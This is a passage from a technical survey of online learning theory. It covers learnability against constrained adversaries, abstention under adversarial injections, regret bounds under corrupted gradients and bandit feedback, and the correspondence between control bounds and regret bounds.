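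Learning from random data requires only that a class of classifiers have a finite VC dimension, but learning from arbitrary data requires a finite Littlestone dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold labels the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force when it chooses each point after seeing the earlier labels. For thresholds this is infinite, although on a computer the number of forced mistakes is finite because inputs have limited precision. If inputs have six decimal places, a learner that always predicts the majority label among the thresholds consistent with the labels so far makes at most about 20 mistakes.

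### Limits on the adversary's distributions

The midpoint attack works because the adversary can place the next point in an arbitrarily narrow gap. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* studies an adversary who picks a distribution from an allowed class in each round, and the point is then drawn at random from that distribution. The best-known case is the smoothed adversary, whose distribution may have density at most 1/σ times that of a fixed base distribution. With a uniform base and σ = 0.01, the next point lands in a gap of width one millionth with probability at most one in ten thousand.

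If a class has VC dimension d and one of its classifiers fits all the labels, the regret against a smoothed adversary is at most of order d log(T/σ). For arbitrary labels, it is at most of order √(dT log T · log(T/σ)). Both bounds hold against adaptive adversaries and are optimal up to factors of log T.

Smoothness is sufficient but not necessary. For thresholds, learning is possible exactly when there are a base distribution μ₀ and a function ρ, with ρ(ε) going to 0 as ε does, such that every allowed distribution μ satisfies

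μ(I) ≤ ρ(μ₀(I)) for every interval I

An interval that is rare under the base distribution must also be rare under every distribution the adversary may use. Linear classifiers need the same condition for every strip between two parallel hyperplanes. The learner doesn't have to know which distributions are allowed. When some linear classifier fits all the labels, the learner can find the regions where all classifiers consistent with the labels so far agree on 0 or on 1, and predict the label of the region nearer to the new point.

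The general test of learnability against adaptive adversaries uses critical points. A point is critical at depth k if, whichever label it receives, the adversary can still threaten k − 1 further mistakes. A class is learnable exactly when, for every ε > 0, there is a depth at which every allowed distribution gives the critical points a probability below ε. These conditions suit an environment that varies within limits, but they don't cover an attacker who can type any input.

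### Permission to abstain

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) lets the attacker inject any number of points of its choice, but also lets the learner abstain. In each round the attacker either injects a point or lets a random clean one through, and it must decide before seeing the clean point. The learner predicts 0 or 1 or abstains, and then sees the correct label. It is penalized for every mistake and for every abstention on a clean point. Abstaining on an injected point is not penalized, but the learner never finds out which points were injected.

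For thresholds, the learner can abstain inside the gap and predict everywhere else. It never makes a mistake, and it abstains on at most about 2 log T clean points on average, however many points the attacker injects. The argument for random data still applies because injected points with correct labels can only narrow the gap. The guarantee requires correct labels. If the true threshold is 0.5 and the attacker gives the point 0.9 the label 0, the learner will misclassify every point from 0.5 up to 0.9 instead of abstaining.

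Abstaining whenever in doubt is too cautious for richer classes. If the positive points may form two intervals, the second could lie almost anywhere, so the learner would abstain on nearly everything. Goel and colleagues suggest predicting when the neighbours on both sides have the same label. With at most d intervals, the learner then makes at most d mistakes, since each mistake reveals a new interval or a new gap.

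For any class of VC dimension d, Goel and colleagues give a learner that makes at most d² log T expected mistakes and at most 6d expected clean abstentions. This learner has to know the distribution of the clean points, though not their labels. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improve the result. For any β above 0, their learner guarantees, against an adaptive attacker,

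mistakes ≤ d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) and expected clean abstentions ≤ 2T/β

When β = T = 10,000 and d = 10, the new upper bounds are 320 mistakes and 2 expected clean abstentions, compared with 921 and 60 for the earlier bounds. The earlier mistake bound is slightly smaller when d is 3 or less.

The proof measures the remaining uncertainty with a single number. Let V be the set of classifiers still under consideration and ρ_k(V) the probability that V shatters k fresh clean points. The potential is

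Θ(V) = Σ β^k ρ_k(V), for k from 0 to d

The learner computes what the potential would be after each possible label. If both values exceed three quarters of the current potential, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label with the larger value. If that prediction is wrong, the potential drops to the smaller value, a decrease of at least a quarter. The potential starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, which limits the number of mistakes.

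Abstentions on clean points are rare for a related reason. The potentials for the two labels of a point x add up to at most Θ(V) plus an extra term, which counts the sets that V can shatter together with x. When x is a clean draw, this term averages at most Θ(V)/β, because adding a random point to a random set of k points gives a random set of k + 1. The learner abstains only if the term exceeds Θ(V)/2, which by Markov's inequality has probability at most 2/β in each clean round.

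For thresholds, Θ = 1 + βp, where p is the probability that a clean point falls in the gap. The learner predicts the label that, if correct, leaves the larger part of the gap, until p drops below 1/β and it starts abstaining on most points in the gap. Each mistake at least halves p, so with β = T = 10,000 the learner makes at most 15 mistakes. By the time it abstains, p is below 1/10,000, so the expected number of clean points in the gap over the whole run is less than one.

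### When the clean distribution is unknown

A learner that must estimate the clean distribution from the contaminated stream does much worse. Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that an attacker can force the combined number of mistakes and abstentions on clean points to order √T, even if the attacker is oblivious and the class has VC dimension 1. In their construction, the points are nodes of a tree, and the correct classifier labels as positive the nodes on one hidden path from the root. If there are 10,000 rounds, the attacker divides them into 100 blocks. In each block, the learner sees random children of the current node on the path, and about one in a hundred of them is positive.

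One randomly chosen block contains the clean data and the attacker supplies the other 99, but all the blocks look alike to the learner. An abstention therefore has a 1% chance of falling on clean data, and until the positive child appears, a prediction has about a 1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of abstentions on clean data plus wrong predictions over the run is of order 100. A learner that knew the clean distribution could tell which block is clean.

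Several learners match this limit or come close to it. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gives the first of these that works for every class of finite VC dimension. The table shows how the combined error grows when each learner balances its mistakes against its clean abstentions.

| Result | Classes covered | Attacker | Combined error, up to constants |
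|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | VC dimension 1 | Adaptive | √(T log T) |
| Edelman and Goel | Linear classifiers in the plane | Adaptive | T^(2/3), times powers of log T |
| Yu and Blanchard | VC dimension d | Oblivious | d²(log T)^(5/3) T^(3/4) |
| Blanchard and colleagues | VC dimension d | Oblivious | √(dT) |

Blanchard and colleagues also prove that √(dT) is optimal, and more generally that a learner can trade T^α mistakes for dT^(1−α) clean abstentions but cannot do better. Their learner counts the sets of past points whose labels the rest of the data do not determine, giving older points more weight. It does not estimate probabilities, because an attacker can distort such estimates by injecting copies of old points. The guarantee needs only that the clean points arrive in random order. A variant that sees no label after abstaining, as when a moderation system discards the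 item, has the same guarantee up to constants.

Adaptive attackers are harder to handle because they can interfere with what the learner infers from the stream. For linear classifiers with p features, Blanchard and colleagues prove bounds of order T^α + p⁵ log⁵ T on mistakes and p⁵T^(1−α) log⁵ T on clean abstentions. The dependence on T is nearly optimal, but the other factors are large. With α = 1/2, two features and a hidden constant of 1, the abstention bound falls below T only once T reaches around 10²⁰. Yu and Blanchard leave open whether every class of finite VC dimension can be learned against adaptive attackers at this kind of rate.

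## How does regret grow with the amount of corrupted feedback?

The abstention results assume that every label is correct. If an attacker can falsify the feedback, clean regret (regret measured on the losses before corruption) must depend on how much the attacker changes. The best bounds add a multiple of the corruption budget C to the ordinary regret. The size of that multiple depends on what the learner observes, whether the attacker sees the learner's choice first, and whether the learner knows C.

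### Corrupted gradients in a bounded set

Suppose a learner runs gradient descent on a convex set of diameter D. The true gradient g(t) has length at most G, but the learner receives g̃(t) and shortens it to length G if it is longer. Let C be the sum of ‖g(t) − g̃(t)‖ over the run. By the inequality of Zhang and Cutkosky, corruption adds at most DC to the gradient-descent bound:

clean regret ≤ DG√T + DC

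The learner doesn't need to know C or detect any corruption.

Clipping long gradients to length G never moves them farther from the true gradients, whose length is at most G. It limits the error in each round to 2G, so k corrupted gradients of any size add at most 2DGk to the regret. With D = G = 1 and T = 10,000, 50 corrupted gradients raise the regret bound from 100 to 200.

The bound can be loose. When an attacker replaced 10,000 clean points centred on 0 with the value 3, the mean estimator's clean regret was about 44,900. For squared loss, changing a point by w changes the gradient by the same amount, so C is about 30,000. On the interval from −3 to 3, DC is about 180,000, four times the actual regret. One factor of two comes from the estimate being only 3 away from the correct value, half the interval's width, and the other from squared loss being flatter near its minimum.

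No learner can avoid a regret penalty proportional to DC. Suppose the learner chooses points from an interval of length D centred on 0. In k rounds the true gradient is G or −G, with the same sign in all k rounds, set by one fair coin toss. The attacker replaces the gradient with 0 in those rounds, and in all other rounds the true gradient is 0. The learner sees the same feedback whichever way the coin lands, so its expected loss is 0, while the better endpoint of the interval has a loss of −kGD/2. Since C = kG, the expected regret is DC/2.

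*Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers* (van Erven, Sachs and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound of order DG(√T + k) without assuming anything about how the outliers arise. *LEARN* (2024) studies the same model for a learner that doesn't know the number of outliers.

### Learners without a bounded set

Many learners, including ordinary logistic regression, have unbounded parameters. The bound then fails because no D limits the distance between θ(t) and u.

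For gradient descent starting at 0, the regret bound is ‖u‖²/(2η) + ηG²T/2, so the best step size η depends on ‖u‖, which the learner doesn't know. Betting algorithms don't need to know it. They keep a stock of imaginary wealth and set θ to a fraction of it. The wealth grows when the next negative gradient points in the same direction as θ and shrinks when it points the opposite way. If u is far away, wealth and θ grow exponentially until θ reaches u. This gives a regret of ‖u‖G√T for every u at once, up to logarithmic factors.

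Exponential growth also lets an attacker push the learner far from the optimum. Suppose a simplified betting learner always stakes half its wealth, its loss is |θ − 1|, and θ is just above 1. If an attacker reverses the sign of 20 gradients in a row, each reversed gradient multiplies θ by 1.5, so θ climbs to about 3,300 and the regret over those 20 rounds is about 6,600. If θ had to stay between 0 and 2, the regret over the same rounds would be at most 20. Zhang and Cutkosky found the same runaway behaviour in a standard betting algorithm when they reversed 20 of 400 gradients.

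Their remedy combines shortened gradients with a penalty on large parameters. Let k be either the number of corrupted rounds or the total corruption divided by G. The corruption can mislead the learner by at most about kG times the largest ‖θ(t)‖, so the penalties over the run have to add up to at least that much. They also have to cost a fixed u only about kG‖u‖. A constant penalty of kG‖θ‖ would charge u that amount in every round. Zhang and Cutkosky instead use, apart from a small constant,

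r(t) = kG‖θ(t)‖^p / S(t)^(1−1/p), where S(t) = Σ ‖θ(i)‖^p for i ≤ t and p = ln T

Since S(t) never exceeds S(T), the penalties add up to at least kG·S(T)^(1/p). This is at least kG times the largest ‖θ(t)‖. If ‖θ(t)‖ stays equal to ‖u‖, the penalty in round t is kG‖u‖/t^(1−1/p), and the total is only about 2.7 ln T times kG‖u‖. So the penalty is large only when θ becomes large compared with its past values.

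The resulting regret is at most of order

‖u‖G(√T + k)

up to logarithmic factors, and a matching lower bound shows that this is the best possible order. Corruption therefore makes little difference until k reaches about √T. Compared with u = 0, the regret stays constant at any k, so the learner never does much worse than a default setting placed at 0.

This learner has to know both k and G. If it doesn't know G, it can't tell a large true gradient from a false one, even after the run. Zhang and Cutkosky start with a low threshold and double it only after more than k gradients have exceeded it, since at least one of those must be real. Van Erven and colleagues had a filter with a similar purpose, but it needed memory in proportion to k. Because the learner can't scale its penalty to G, it also uses occasional quadratic penalties. These cancel the error because G‖θ‖ − ‖θ‖² is never more than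 G²/4, but they leave an additional regret of order

(‖u‖² + G²)k

The additional term can be much larger than the bound for known G. With ‖u‖ = 1, G = 100, k = 100 and T = 10,000, the bound for known G is 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The additional term is about 1,000,000, as much regret as a learner that stayed at 0 could have. Zhang and Cutkosky leave open whether the factor k in this term is necessary.

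### How to mislead an optimistic learner

In the gradient problem, the learner receives feedback whatever it does, but in a bandit problem it chooses one of K actions in each round and sees only that action's reward. For example, a shop that shows each visitor one advertisement doesn't find out whether the visitor would have clicked on another. Regret is the difference between the best action's mean reward and the chosen action's mean reward, summed over all rounds.

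If the rewards are random, optimism is a good strategy. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule scores each action by its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of times the learner has tried that action, and picks the action with the highest score. Actions with few trials get a large bonus, so the learner still tries them occasionally. The rule's regret grows only as log T.

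An attacker can exploit the small number of checks. Suppose action A gives an average reward of 0.6 and action B gives 0.5, and the attacker changes A's reward to 0 whenever the learner chooses A. Over 10,000 rounds, B's score falls to about 0.54, and A's score drops below that after the learner has tried A about 63 times. The attacker changes the rewards by a total of about 38, and the learner chooses B in more than 99% of rounds, for a regret of about 990. Over a million rounds, a total change of about 65 causes a regret of about 100,000.

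In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, Di and Gu (2026) credit Jun and colleagues (2018) with showing that a small corruption budget is enough to steer standard bandit algorithms towards an action of the attacker's choice. In click fraud, for example, a bot repeatedly triggers a competitor's advertisement without clicking on it, which makes the advertisement look unpopular to the platform.

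EXP3 is more robust to corrupted feedback because it does not depend on any assumption about how the rewards are generated. But its regret is of order √T even when almost all of the rewards are random and UCB's regret would be of order log T.

### From a multiplied penalty to an added one

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced a model between these two cases. The rewards are random, but an attacker may alter them by a total of C, the sum over rounds of the largest change to any action's reward. The learner doesn't know C.

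The learner runs several copies of an elimination algorithm, which tries the actions in turn and drops any that is clearly worse than another. Each round is assigned to one copy at random. A copy that receives a fraction p of the rounds also receives, on average, a fraction p of the total corruption C, so a copy with p ≈ 1/C receives about one unit of corruption and behaves almost as if the data were clean. When a copy drops an action, every copy that receives rounds more often must drop it too.

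However, a reliable copy needs about C times as many rounds to reach a conclusion, and the faster copies may choose a bad action in the meantime. The corruption therefore multiplies the ordinary regret. Ignoring logarithms, the bound is the sum of (KC + 1)/Δ over the suboptimal actions, where Δ is the gap between an action's mean reward and the best action's.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar, in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced this with an added penalty, again without knowledge of C:

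KC + Σ 1/Δ

For two actions with a gap of 0.1 and C = 100, the corruption contributes about 2,000 to the earlier bound and 200 to the later one, ignoring constants and logarithms. BARBAR, the algorithm with the later bound, never drops an action permanently. It works in epochs.

1. The learner plans λ/Δ̂² trials of each action, where Δ̂ is its current estimate of the action's gap and λ is a large constant. All the estimates start at 1.
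2. In each round of the epoch, it picks an action at random, with probabilities in proportion to the planned trials.
3. At the end, it divides each action's total reward by the planned number of trials. It then subtracts Δ̂/16 from each average and takes the highest result as a cautious estimate of the best reward.
4. The new gap estimate is the difference between this best reward and the action's own average, but at least 2^(−m) after epoch m. The learner discards the epoch's rewards and starts the next epoch.

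Choosing actions at random limits how much an attacker can distort the estimates within an epoch. Suppose the attacker adds a total corruption of c during an epoch of N rounds. An action with n planned trials receives about a fraction n/N of it, so the action's average is off by about c/N, however often it is chosen. The next epoch is at most 4K times as long, so an error of c/N per round adds at most about 4Kc to the regret. After that, the effect on the estimates shrinks by a factor of eight per epoch while the epochs become about four times as long, so the added regret roughly halves each epoch. Summed over all epochs, the regret due to corruption is of order KC.

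The guarantee describes how regret grows, but its constants are too large to be useful for short runs. With two actions, a planned run of 10,000 rounds and 99% confidence, the value of λ in the proof makes the first epoch about 20,400 rounds long, so the run would end before the first epoch does. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which BARBAR's regret is of order KC, and leave open whether another algorithm can remove the factor K in general.

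Some dependence on C is unavoidable. Lykouris and colleagues prove that if a learner's regret is of order (log T)/Δ on clean data, then for any ε > 0, corruption of order T^ε can cause regret of order T^ε with constant probability. This holds even if the learner knows C.

### Attackers who see the action first

BARBAR's guarantee assumes that the attacker chooses how to alter the feedback before the learner draws an action. Di and Gu call this a weak attacker, and one that chooses afterwards a strong attacker. This distinction, like the one between oblivious and adaptive adversaries, matters only if the learner makes random choices.

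A simple attack shows how much a strong attacker gains. Suppose one of d actions has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. The attacker reports 0 whenever the learner tries the good action, so all the actions look the same until the attacker's budget C runs out. In the first dC/2 rounds, the learner can try at most half of the actions C or more times. If the good action is equally likely to be any of the d actions, then with probability at least 1/2 the learner has tried it fewer than C times, and its regret is at least dC/2 − C. With d = 10 and C = 100, that is 400. A weak attacker would have to use 1 unit of its budget in every round, whether or not the learner was about to try the good action, so its budget would run out after 100 rounds.

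Di and Gu study this problem for linear bandits, in which each action is a list of d features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. An adversary may change the true weights from round to round, and the learner may also receive false reports of the rewards. Regret counts only the true rewards.

Bandit learners are most vulnerable to corrupted feedback on actions they rarely choose, because of how they estimate rewards they didn't see. In the simplest version, if a learner chooses an action with probability p and observes the reward y, it records y/p for that action, and it records 0 for that action in rounds when it chooses another. The average is correct, since p × y/p = y. But if p = 0.01, corrupting the observed reward by 1 changes the estimate by 100.

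Over 10,000 rounds, the learner draws this action about 100 times. A strong attacker can wait for those rounds and subtract 1 from the feedback in 50 of them, which lowers the action's estimated total by 5,000, or 0.5 per round. A weak attacker with the same budget has to choose its 50 rounds in advance, and the learner picks another action in most of them, so the attack lowers the estimated total by only 50 on average.

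Di and Gu's learner limits this amplification by giving each action i a radius r(i). It weights the observed rewards so that a corruption c changes the estimate for i by at most 3|c|r(i), whichever action the learner drew. The radii never shrink, so over the run the corruption changes the estimated total for i by at most 3C times i's final radius. The learner cancels this error by giving each action a bonus at least as large, and it needs C as an input to set that bonus.

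For K actions, the regret is at most of order

√(dT log K) + dC

up to logarithmic factors. For general bounded sets of actions, the bound becomes d√T + dC, and it matches the lower bound, also up to logarithms. The previous best bound was √(d³T) + dC. With 100 features and a million rounds, the part that doesn't depend on corruption falls from 1,000,000, which is no guarantee at all, to 100,000. To cover a general set, however, the learner has to replace it with a grid whose size grows exponentially with d, and Di and Gu leave open whether an efficient algorithm can do as well.

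If the true weights stay fixed, a simpler method achieves the same rate. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) fits the weights by least squares but counts some observations less than others. The learner gives each new observation the weight min(1, α/s), where s is the action's uncertainty, which is large when past data contain little information about that action. A corruption c then adds at most α|c| to the error of the fit, so all corruptions together add at most αC.

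With α = √d/C, this is √d, about the same as the error from random noise. Discounting observations slows learning and adds about d^(3/2)/α = dC to the regret, for a total of d√T + dC.

Kim, Lee and Yun (2026), in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits*, extend this weighting to nonlinear rewards, such as click probabilities, and to observations with different amounts of random noise. A click rate averaged over many visitors is more precise than one visitor's response, so a learner would normally give it more weight, but an attacker can falsify it just as easily. Their learner therefore caps the extra weight at a level that depends on how uncertain the action is. The penalty is again of order dC, multiplied by a factor that is large if the reward curve is nearly flat somewhere.

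| Learner | Attacker | Has to know C | Regret, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | Weak | No | Σ (KC + 1)/Δ |
| Gupta and colleagues | Weak | No | KC + Σ 1/Δ |
| He and colleagues | Strong | Yes | d√T + dC |
| Di and Gu, general sets | Strong | Yes | d√T + dC |

### The price of not knowing the budget

In most applications, the learner doesn't know the amount of corruption C in advance. He et al. have the learner guess a level C̄ and set its weights accordingly. If C is at most C̄, the regret is of order d√T + dC̄. If C is larger, there is no useful guarantee, and the regret may grow in proportion to T.

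The natural guess is C̄ = √T, because it leaves the order of the clean regret unchanged. With d = 10 and a million rounds, the bound is then about 20,000 and covers corruption up to 1,000. Covering corruption up to T^(3/4), or about 32,000, raises the bound to about 326,000, even if no attack takes place.

This tradeoff is unavoidable against a strong attacker. He et al. prove that if a learner's clean regret is at most R on every problem, then a corruption level C of order R/d can make its regret grow in proportion to T. A learner with the best possible clean regret, d√T, can therefore have regret proportional to T once C reaches about √T.

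A learner with low regret on clean data must rarely try actions that look bad, so an attacker can hide a good action by corrupting little feedback. Suppose action A gives an average reward of 0.5 and action B gives 0. Each trial of B adds 0.5 to the regret, so a learner with expected clean regret of at most 100 over 10,000 rounds tries B at most 200 times on average. Now suppose B's true average reward is 1, but the attacker subtracts 1 whenever the learner tries it. The learner sees the same data, so it behaves the same way. With a budget of 400, the attacker has at least an even chance of never running out. If the budget lasts, the learner's regret is at least 4,800.

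A learner designed for a known budget of 400 would try B more than 400 times to guard against corrupted feedback. If B were in fact bad, those trials would add at least 200 to its regret, which is more than the learner in the example is designed to allow.

The lower bound doesn't contradict BARBAR's guarantee, which holds at any unknown C, because a weak attacker can't wait until a learner that chooses at random tries B. To hide B completely, the attacker would have to falsify its reward in every round when the learner might try it. He et al. point out that combining their algorithm with an existing method for unknown corruption achieves d√T + dC′ without knowing C′, the corruption measured by the largest alteration to any action in each round. A developer who can't estimate the budget therefore needs to know whether attackers can see what the learner has chosen, as people who rate recommendations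 usually can.

Unknown corruption is also easier to handle if the learner's own choices don't determine what it sees. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) studies a learner that watches someone choose and tries to recommend what that person would prefer. Suppose the person picks a fixed number of items from a changing list, and each item has a hidden value. Choosing item i and leaving out j shows that i is worth more than j. The learner records this as an arrow from i to j and makes recommendations that agree with all the arrows so far.

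If the arrows form a cycle, at least one choice must have been false, and the learner deletes all the arrows and starts again. Each restart requires at least one new false choice, so C false choices can cause at most C restarts. With d items, the regret between restarts is at most of order d log d, and the total is at most of order (C + 1)d log d. Corruption here multiplies the clean regret, which doesn't grow with T. The same argument covers a broader class of choice problems, but it relies on their structure to reveal false choices as cycles.

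### When corruption keeps pace with the data

If a learner's regret is √T + C, its average regret goes to zero as long as C grows more slowly than T. On a growing platform, a fixed number of fake accounts that each send a limited number of reports would meet this condition. If attackers supply a constant share of the feedback, C grows in proportion to T and the average regret may not go to zero.

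Suppose an attacker changes 5% of the gradients by 1 each, with D = G = 1. Over a million rounds, the ordinary regret is at most 1,000 and the corruption totals 50,000, so the regret bound is 0.051 per round. Over a hundred million rounds, it is 0.0501 per round. With more rounds, the ordinary regret's share of this per-round bound shrinks toward zero, but the corruption's share stays at 0.05.

Whether the bound is useful then depends on the multiplier on C. For a linear bandit with ten features and true rewards between −1 and 1, a 5% share of fully falsified rewards contributes up to 0.5 per round to the bound, ignoring constants and logarithms. At 20%, the contribution is 2, the largest regret possible in any round, so the bound guarantees nothing. An attacker can actually cause part of this regret. Over a million rounds, a strong attacker with the 5% budget can hide which of ten actions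 is the good one for 250,000 rounds, and with probability at least one half this causes regret of at least 200,000, or 0.2 per round.

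## How do control bounds and regret bounds convert into each other?

Gain bounds and regret bounds measure different things, but for linear prediction with squared loss, both follow from one line of algebra. In other cases, control engineers have found ways to compute regret bounds with standard software, and online-learning researchers have designed controllers with low regret.

### One identity, two bounds

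Take the least-mean-squares (LMS) rule with learning rate η and compare it with any fixed weights u. In round t, let r(t) be the learner's error on the observed label, v(t) the error of u on the same label, and e(t) = r(t) − v(t) the gap between their predictions. The identity behind the LMS theorem can be written as

(1 − η‖x(t)‖²)r(t)² + e(t)² = v(t)² + [‖u − θ(t)‖² − ‖u − θ(t+1)‖²]/η

In the theorem, u was the true weight vector and v the disturbance, but the identity holds for every u because it relies only on the definition of v.

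Summing over the run cancels the intermediate distances. Suppose η‖x(t)‖² never exceeds some β below 1. Dropping the r² term gives the control bound, and dropping the e² term gives a bound on the learner's loss:

Σe² ≤ Σv² + ‖u − θ(0)‖²/η

Σr² ≤ [Σv² + ‖u − θ(0)‖²/η] / (1 − β)

The scalar mean estimator runs on the draws 1.2, −0.5 and 0.3, with η = 0.1 and comparator u = 0.333. The comparator's squared errors total 1.45 and the starting distance adds 1.11, so the control bound is 2.56, while the actual Σe² is 0.23. The loss bound is 2.84, and the actual Σr² is 1.88.

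Kivinen, Warmuth and Hassibi (2006), in *The p-Norm Generalization of the LMS Algorithm for Adaptive Filtering*, compare these two bounds and identify the main difference as the factor 1/(1 − β), which makes the learning rate hard to tune for prediction. The table shows both bounds for 10,000 rounds in which the feature vectors have length 1, the starting distance is 1, and u has a squared error of 1 per round.

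| η | Bound on Σe² | Bound on regret, Σr² − Σv² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,100 | 202 |
| 0.1 | 10,010 | 1,122 |
| 0.9 | 10,001 | 90,011 |

The control bound is slightly lower for fast learning because only the starting term depends on η. The regret bound is much lower for slow learning because a fast learner fits the noise in each label, which increases its error on the next one.

Kivinen and colleagues also apply a proof technique from online learning to filtering. They replace the squared distance to u with other measures of progress, which gives a family of learners indexed by p, with LMS at p = 2. The multiplier on Σv² stays at 1, so the protection against disturbances is the same, but the term for how far the learner starts from u changes. If there are 1,000 features, all equal to 1 or −1, and u puts weight 1 on a single feature, that term is 1,000 for LMS and about 35 for p ≈ 14. LMS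 has the better bound in the opposite case, where u uses every feature but each input has only one nonzero feature.

### Is the label true or corrupted?

The control bound applies to clean losses and the regret bound to observed losses. In filtering, the learner sees only a corrupted copy of the true output as its label, so it can't compute its own loss. In prediction, the label is the outcome itself. If an attacker falsifies labels, the control bound is therefore the relevant one, with u set to the true weights.

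A filtering guarantee can still be turned into a loss bound without looking inside its proof, but the conversion is expensive. Since r = e + v, a learner with Σe² ≤ Σv² has Σr² ≤ 4Σv², and equality occurs when e and v agree in every round. *A Last-Step Regression Algorithm for Non-Stationary Online Learning* applies this conversion to an H∞ filter that follows a drifting comparator u(t). The filter's guarantee is

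Σe² ≤ aΣv² + b‖u(1)‖² + cΣ‖u(t+1) − u(t)‖², with a > 1

The resulting loss bound multiplies the comparator's loss by (1 + √a)², which is more than 4. If the comparator loses 0.1 per round, the bound allows the learner to lose more than 0.4 per round, so it does not rule out regret proportional to T. If the comparator fits almost perfectly, the factor hardly matters. The same paper derives another algorithm, LASER, directly from regret. LASER's bound has a factor of 1 on the comparator's loss but depends less favourably on the drift.

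The simulation results are consistent with this comparison. On noiseless data whose drift slowed over time, the H∞ filter beat an algorithm designed for such drift, but its performance fell when the labels were noisy. The filter's guarantee also requires b and c to be large enough for the size of the features, a condition the printed theorem omits. For example, if there is a single feature equal to 1, the filter starts at 0 and the first label is u, then the first prediction is off by u. The bound limits the error energy in that round to bu², so b must be at least 1.

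### Replacing the gradient with an inequality

The LMS identity works because the gradient of squared loss has a known formula. For other losses, control engineers use integral quadratic constraints (IQCs), which are quadratic inequalities that the inputs and outputs of an unknown component must satisfy. Suppose a loss of one parameter has curvature between m and L. Let d be the distance from θ to the minimum, with its sign, and g the gradient at θ. Then g lies between md and Ld, so

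(Ld − g)(g − md) ≥ 0

A proof that uses only this inequality covers every loss with curvature in that range.

Jakob and Iannelli (2025), in *Online Convex Optimization and Integral Quadratic Constraints*, use such inequalities to bound dynamic regret, which compares the learner's loss in each round with the minimum of that round's loss function. They split the algorithm into a linear system, which stores the parameters and any momentum terms, and a gradient oracle, which takes the current parameters and returns a gradient to the linear system. Only the oracle changes from round to round.

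The method looks for an energy V, a weighted squared distance between the algorithm's state and the state it would have at the current optimum. It also looks for numbers s > 0 and λ ≥ 0 such that, for every possible d and g,

V(after the step) − V(before) + 2s·gd + λ(Ld − g)(g − md) ≤ 0

The last term on the left is never negative, and convexity makes gd at least as large as the excess loss. Each step therefore lowers V by at least 2s times that round's excess loss. Finding V, s and λ is a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, which standard software can solve. The program's size need not grow with the number of parameters.

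Between rounds the optimum moves, which can raise V. If the feasible states are at most R apart and p is the largest weight in V, a move of length Δ raises V by at most 3pRΔ. Adding up all the rounds gives

dynamic regret ≤ [V(1) + 3pR × path length] / (2s)

where the path length is the total distance the optimum moves.

For gradient descent with learning rate 1/L, the search is easy by hand. The squared distance after a step is d² − 2gd/L + g²/L². Since g has the same sign as d and is no larger in magnitude than Ld, we have g² ≤ Lgd, and the squared distance therefore falls by at least gd/L. So V = d² works with s = 1/(2L), and the factor p/s is 2L.

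Jakob and Iannelli solved the program numerically for gradient descent with one or more steps per round, Nesterov's method and another accelerated method. The factor p/s grew in proportion to the condition number L/m. The other accelerated method had the smallest factor, and ten gradient steps per round gave a better bound than fewer steps. For Nesterov's method, the program had no solution once the condition number reached about 8.5. This does not prove that the method fails, because the test is sufficient but not necessary, and a more refined test gave finite bounds for the method at higher condition numbers.

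### The moving optimum as a disturbance

The refined test treats the movement of the optimum as an input that disturbs the algorithm. It leads to a bound of the form

dynamic regret ≤ [V(1) + 4λF + γΣΔ(t)²] / (2s)

Here Δ(t) is the optimum's movement in round t, and F is the function variation, the sum over rounds of the largest change in the loss at any point. Apart from F, this is a gain bound in which the excess loss is the error and the optimum's movement is the disturbance.

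The mean estimator needs no F term, because its loss has a curvature of exactly 1. Suppose each round supplies the average a(t) of a large batch, and the loss is ½(a(t) − θ)². With η = 0.1, the gap d(t) = θ(t) − a(t) satisfies d(t+1) = 0.9d(t) + Δ(t), where Δ(t) = a(t) − a(t+1). The new gap is a weighted average of d(t) and 10Δ(t), so d(t+1)² ≤ 0.9d(t)² + 10Δ(t)². Summing over the run gives

dynamic regret = ½Σd² ≤ 5d(0)² + 50ΣΔ²

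If the average moves by 0.01 per round for 10,000 rounds, the bound is 50 plus the starting term. The estimate lags the average by about 0.1, which adds 0.005 per round, or 50 in total, so the bound is essentially exact.

Dynamic regret, like ordinary regret, can be low when the learner follows an attacker. Suppose the attacker controls all the data, moves the batch average from 0 to 3 in 300 steps of 0.01, and then holds it there. The squared movements sum to 0.03, so the dynamic regret is at most 1.5 over a run of any length, even though the estimate ends at 3. If the attacker instead jumps straight to 3, as in the earlier example, the estimate ends in the same place but the regret is about 24.

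Jakob and Iannelli say the refined bound requires neither bounded gradients nor a bounded feasible set. But without a bounded set, F is often infinite. For example, the difference between ½(θ − 1)² and ½θ² grows without limit as θ does. The proof depends only on the changes in loss at the points the algorithm visits and at the optima, so a finite version is possible if those points stay in a bounded region.

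### Regret for a system with a state

Online-learning researchers have also gone the other way and used regret to design controllers. Hazan, Kakade and Singh (2020), in *The Nonstochastic Control Problem*, study a linear system

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)

where x is now the system's state, u the learner's action and w a bounded disturbance of any kind. After each action, the learner sees a convex cost that depends on the state and the action. Its regret compares its total cost with that of the best linear controller, u = −Kx, chosen with knowledge of all the costs and disturbances. This benchmark pays for the states that it would itself have reached, which makes the measure a form of policy regret.

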